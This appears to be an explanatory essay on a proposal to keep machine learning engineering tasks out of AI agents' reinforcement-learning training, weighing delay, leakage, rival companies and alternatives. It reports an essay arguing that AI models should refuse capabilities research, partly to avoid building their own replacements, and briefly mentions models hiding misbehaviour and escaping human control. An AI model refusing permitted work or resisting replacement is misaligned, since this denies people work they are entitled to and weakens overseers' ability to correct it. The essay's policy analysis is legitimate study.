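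OpenAI argues that an automated AI researcher can also be an automated safety researcher. But Chan and colleagues point out that safety research may be harder to speed up than capabilities research because safety is harder to measure, especially if a model hides its misbehaviour. If so, training on graded tasks mostly helps capabilities research, and excluding machine learning engineering tasks would slow capabilities research more than safety research. The exclusion could still delay automated tools for overseeing AI systems, which Chan and colleagues list among the possible benefits of automation.

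A developer could train a separate model on the excluded tasks for its safety staff. That model would be just as good at capabilities research, so the developer would have to control who used it and for what.

### The case for slowing AI research

Supporters of a slowdown single out AI research because automating it could speed up every other kind of AI progress. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025. Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants said it would amplify other AI risks, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, so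 those who agreed to take part may have been unusually concerned about these risks.

A simple calculation shows how steady progress could become runaway progress, the danger that MacAskill's proposal is meant to prevent. Suppose AI systems take 12 months to double their research ability, and each later doubling takes 80% as long as the one before because better systems do the research faster. The doublings take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on. Even an endless series of them would add up to only

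12 / (1 − 0.8) = 60 months

Shortages of chips and electricity would stop the doublings well before then, but progress could become extremely fast first. If the difficulty of finding good ideas grew faster than AI systems improved, each doubling would take longer than the last and progress would not accelerate out of control.

An exclusion could help in two ways. If it lengthened the first doubling from 12 months to 13, and the later ones in proportion, the total time would rise from 60 months to 65. If it instead made each generation less useful for building the next, so that each doubling took 85% as long as the one before rather than 80%, the total would rise to 80 months. Nobody knows the true ratio between successive doubling times, or how much an exclusion would change it.

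METR's figures allow a rough estimate of the possible delay. If an exclusion removed a quarter of AI's contribution, Anthropic's pace would fall from 1.9 to about 1.7 times its old pace, and progress that now takes a year would take a little over 13 months. The quarter is an assumption, since no one has measured this effect on a frontier model.

A delay is useful only if people use the extra time. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, and The Straits Times reports that this helped the company move staff to security and monitoring and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. If that is right, a month gained each year would help only alongside stronger measures.

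### How much leakage weakens the rule

Critics can argue that agents would still gain machine learning engineering skill in other ways. One participant told Field and colleagues that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Surge AI's results with ordinary coding tasks support this argument, as does the progress agents make when given a day to search.

Developers could also get around an exclusion by using older models. Anthropic already sells Claude Fable 5.2 for machine learning research loops. If an exclusion began tomorrow, Anthropic could keep using that model for machine learning work and use its successors for everything else, unless the rule also required developers to retire their older models.

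A developer that stopped training on machine learning tasks would probably spend the freed computing power on other environments, perhaps including the long coding tasks that transfer best. On 7 August OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have dangerous hacking skills. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

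Supporters can reply that these substitutes take time and chips. Leakage also reduces the rule's drawbacks, since whatever restores an AI company's ability to train small models restores the hospital's too. Someone who wants a modest delay with modest drawbacks may therefore accept a leaky rule, but it would not satisfy anyone who wants to keep AI research ability below a fixed limit. Filtering machine learning out of the pretraining data as well might withhold more ability, but would probably also make the agents worse at ordinary programming.

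Participants in Field and colleagues' study disagreed about "red lines", limits that trigger a strong response when a developer crosses them. A forecasting researcher said, "The more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger. An exclusion rule has this weakness, because a developer can follow it exactly and still produce a model that is excellent at AI research. A limit on a model's AI research ability would track the danger more closely but be harder to verify.

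### Whether rivals would follow

A company that adopted the rule alone could lose its lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the rule made a year's progress take 13.3 months, a company with a three-month lead over an otherwise equal rival would lose it in about two and a half years. The company would then have less influence over how others build AI.

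Some critics doubt that competitors would accept limits. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, gives a slowdown "zero chance" and says Elon Musk would never agree to one. One of Field and colleagues' participants expected getting people to verify compliance with red lines would be "a nightmare".

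Governments could require every large developer to exclude these tasks, so that no company had to go first. An exclusion might be easier to accept than a halt because companies could keep training and selling agents for nearly all other work. Inspectors could check compliance by recomputing updates from stored rollouts, although nobody appears to have done this for a frontier model. Binding Chinese developers would still require an international agreement.

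Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also thinks a company can influence its rivals by example. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become more interested in the practices. That might help spread a rule that is easy to follow, but competitors have a strong reason not to copy a rule that slows research. Amodei recommends a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for new models, and Anthropic has so far adopted a period of 14 days.

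### Whether engineering is the bottleneck

An exclusion mostly withholds skill at carrying out experiments, so it will make little difference if AI research is mainly limited by a shortage of good ideas or chips. In 15 of Field and colleagues' interviews, participants distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. In 11 interviews, participants named computing power as a possible limit.

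Recent tests support the point about ideas. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded them by the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. Epoch AI studies trends in AI and does not build frontier models, so the tests are only indirect evidence about AI development.

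The gap may also be closing. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Fable's successor scored 17 points higher a month later.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. An exclusion would remove practice at the checkable kind, where agents are already strong. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks, so on their view, an exclusion may matter less than preparing institutions for capable AI.

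However, slow adoption is a weaker obstacle inside AI companies, which may not take years to reorganise even if hospitals and government offices do. OpenAI's median researcher used coding agents only modestly in January but relied on them every day by mid-August.

Anthropic responds to the objection about ideas by arguing that Claude can speed up research without good research judgement, because each person can direct many more experiments if Claude does most of the other work. Anthropic also sees early signs that Claude's judgement is improving. Its researchers collected 129 moments at which a person had steered a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the person's choice in 51% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 64% for Mythos Preview. Because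 the researchers deliberately picked moments when people chose badly, the models may not have better judgement than people in general.

How much the bottleneck matters depends partly on timing. Suppose carrying out experiments takes 60% of research time and people do the rest. If agents make that part s times as fast, then by the formula for kernels,

overall research speedup = 1 / (0.4 + 0.6/s)

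| Speed of experimental work | Overall speedup | Overall speedup if an exclusion halves the agents' speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.82 | 1.43 |
| 20 times | 2.33 | 2.17 |

Halving the agents' speed slows research by about 21% in the first case but only 7% in the second, because once experiments are very fast, deciding what to try takes up most of the time. On this model, an exclusion would be more effective if it began before agents became very fast.

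A shortage of chips could make the exclusion more effective. When experiments queue for GPUs, an agent that stops bad runs early saves GPU time as well as coding time. Training on ordinary coding tasks may not teach that skill well, so the exclusion might keep agents from learning some of the skills an AI company most needs.

### Three alternatives

An exclusion limits which tasks a model is trained on through reinforcement learning, whereas other measures would limit which requests the model accepts, which companies may use it, or when research can begin.

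| Measure | Whom it limits | What leaks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusion rule | Developers while they train models, and later everyone who uses them | General coding skill, search, older models, further training | Weaker machine learning help, including for safety research |
| Training models to refuse capabilities research | Users, and the developer if it keeps no unrestricted copy | Disguised requests, further training to remove the refusals | Refusals of harmless work |
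| Barring the leading company from using its top model for frontier research | One company at a time | Rivals' research, the leader's older models | Slower research at the leading company |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic, voluntarily | Older models during the wait, the new model afterwards | Two weeks without the new model for capabilities research |

In *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, an essay addressed to future AI systems, Manheim argues that models should decline research unless its benefits are overwhelmingly for safety, partly because each model would be helping to build its own replacement. Developers could train models to refuse for a different reason, such as the risk to people. They would have good grounds to avoid teaching self-preservation, since a model that resists replacement may also resist correction.

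If a model refused only some machine learning tasks, it could still do others that an exclusion would make it worse at. For example, it could help a hospital retrain its appointment model and decline to improve the pretraining of a frontier model. But the model would still have the skills to do what it refused, and the developer could remove the refusals for its own staff. Manheim acknowledges that AI companies could also try again until their models complied. With an exclusion, the model would have practised fewer machine learning tasks, so it would be somewhat less capable even when it was willing to help.

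Howard (2026) proposes reversing the Fable 5 safeguard by barring the company with the top-ranked model from using it for frontier research while giving everyone else access. The proposal is a challenge to companies that say they want a slowdown, though Howard does not want one. It is also meant to prevent one company from gaining too much power.

The frontier could keep advancing, though perhaps more slowly, as companies took turns in the lead, so Howard's argument that it would stop by definition doesn't quite follow. The second-placed company could use the top model to build a better one. It would then become the leader and have to stop using its own best model while others caught up. A regulator would also need an agreed ranking, which would be hard to get when two companies' models are nearly tied.

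Anthropic's 14-day wait is much more limited than an exclusion. The commitment, quoted in Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), applies to each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" and bars its use in research to improve future models' capabilities. Safety researchers can use the new model immediately, so the wait avoids one of the main drawbacks of an exclusion. Anthropic would need to separate safety research from capabilities research, which may be difficult when an experiment serves both.

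Häggström considers the wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and no progress occurred during the waits, six 14-day waits would add only 84 days. In Lifland's model, applying Anthropic's wait throughout the period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland describes all these estimates as highly uncertain.

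Nobody appears to have modelled an exclusion in the same way. A developer could adopt both measures, since a wait delays the use of a new model and an exclusion would make the model less useful for AI research once the wait ended. Both measures would be weaker for as long as the developer kept using older models that had practised machine learning tasks.
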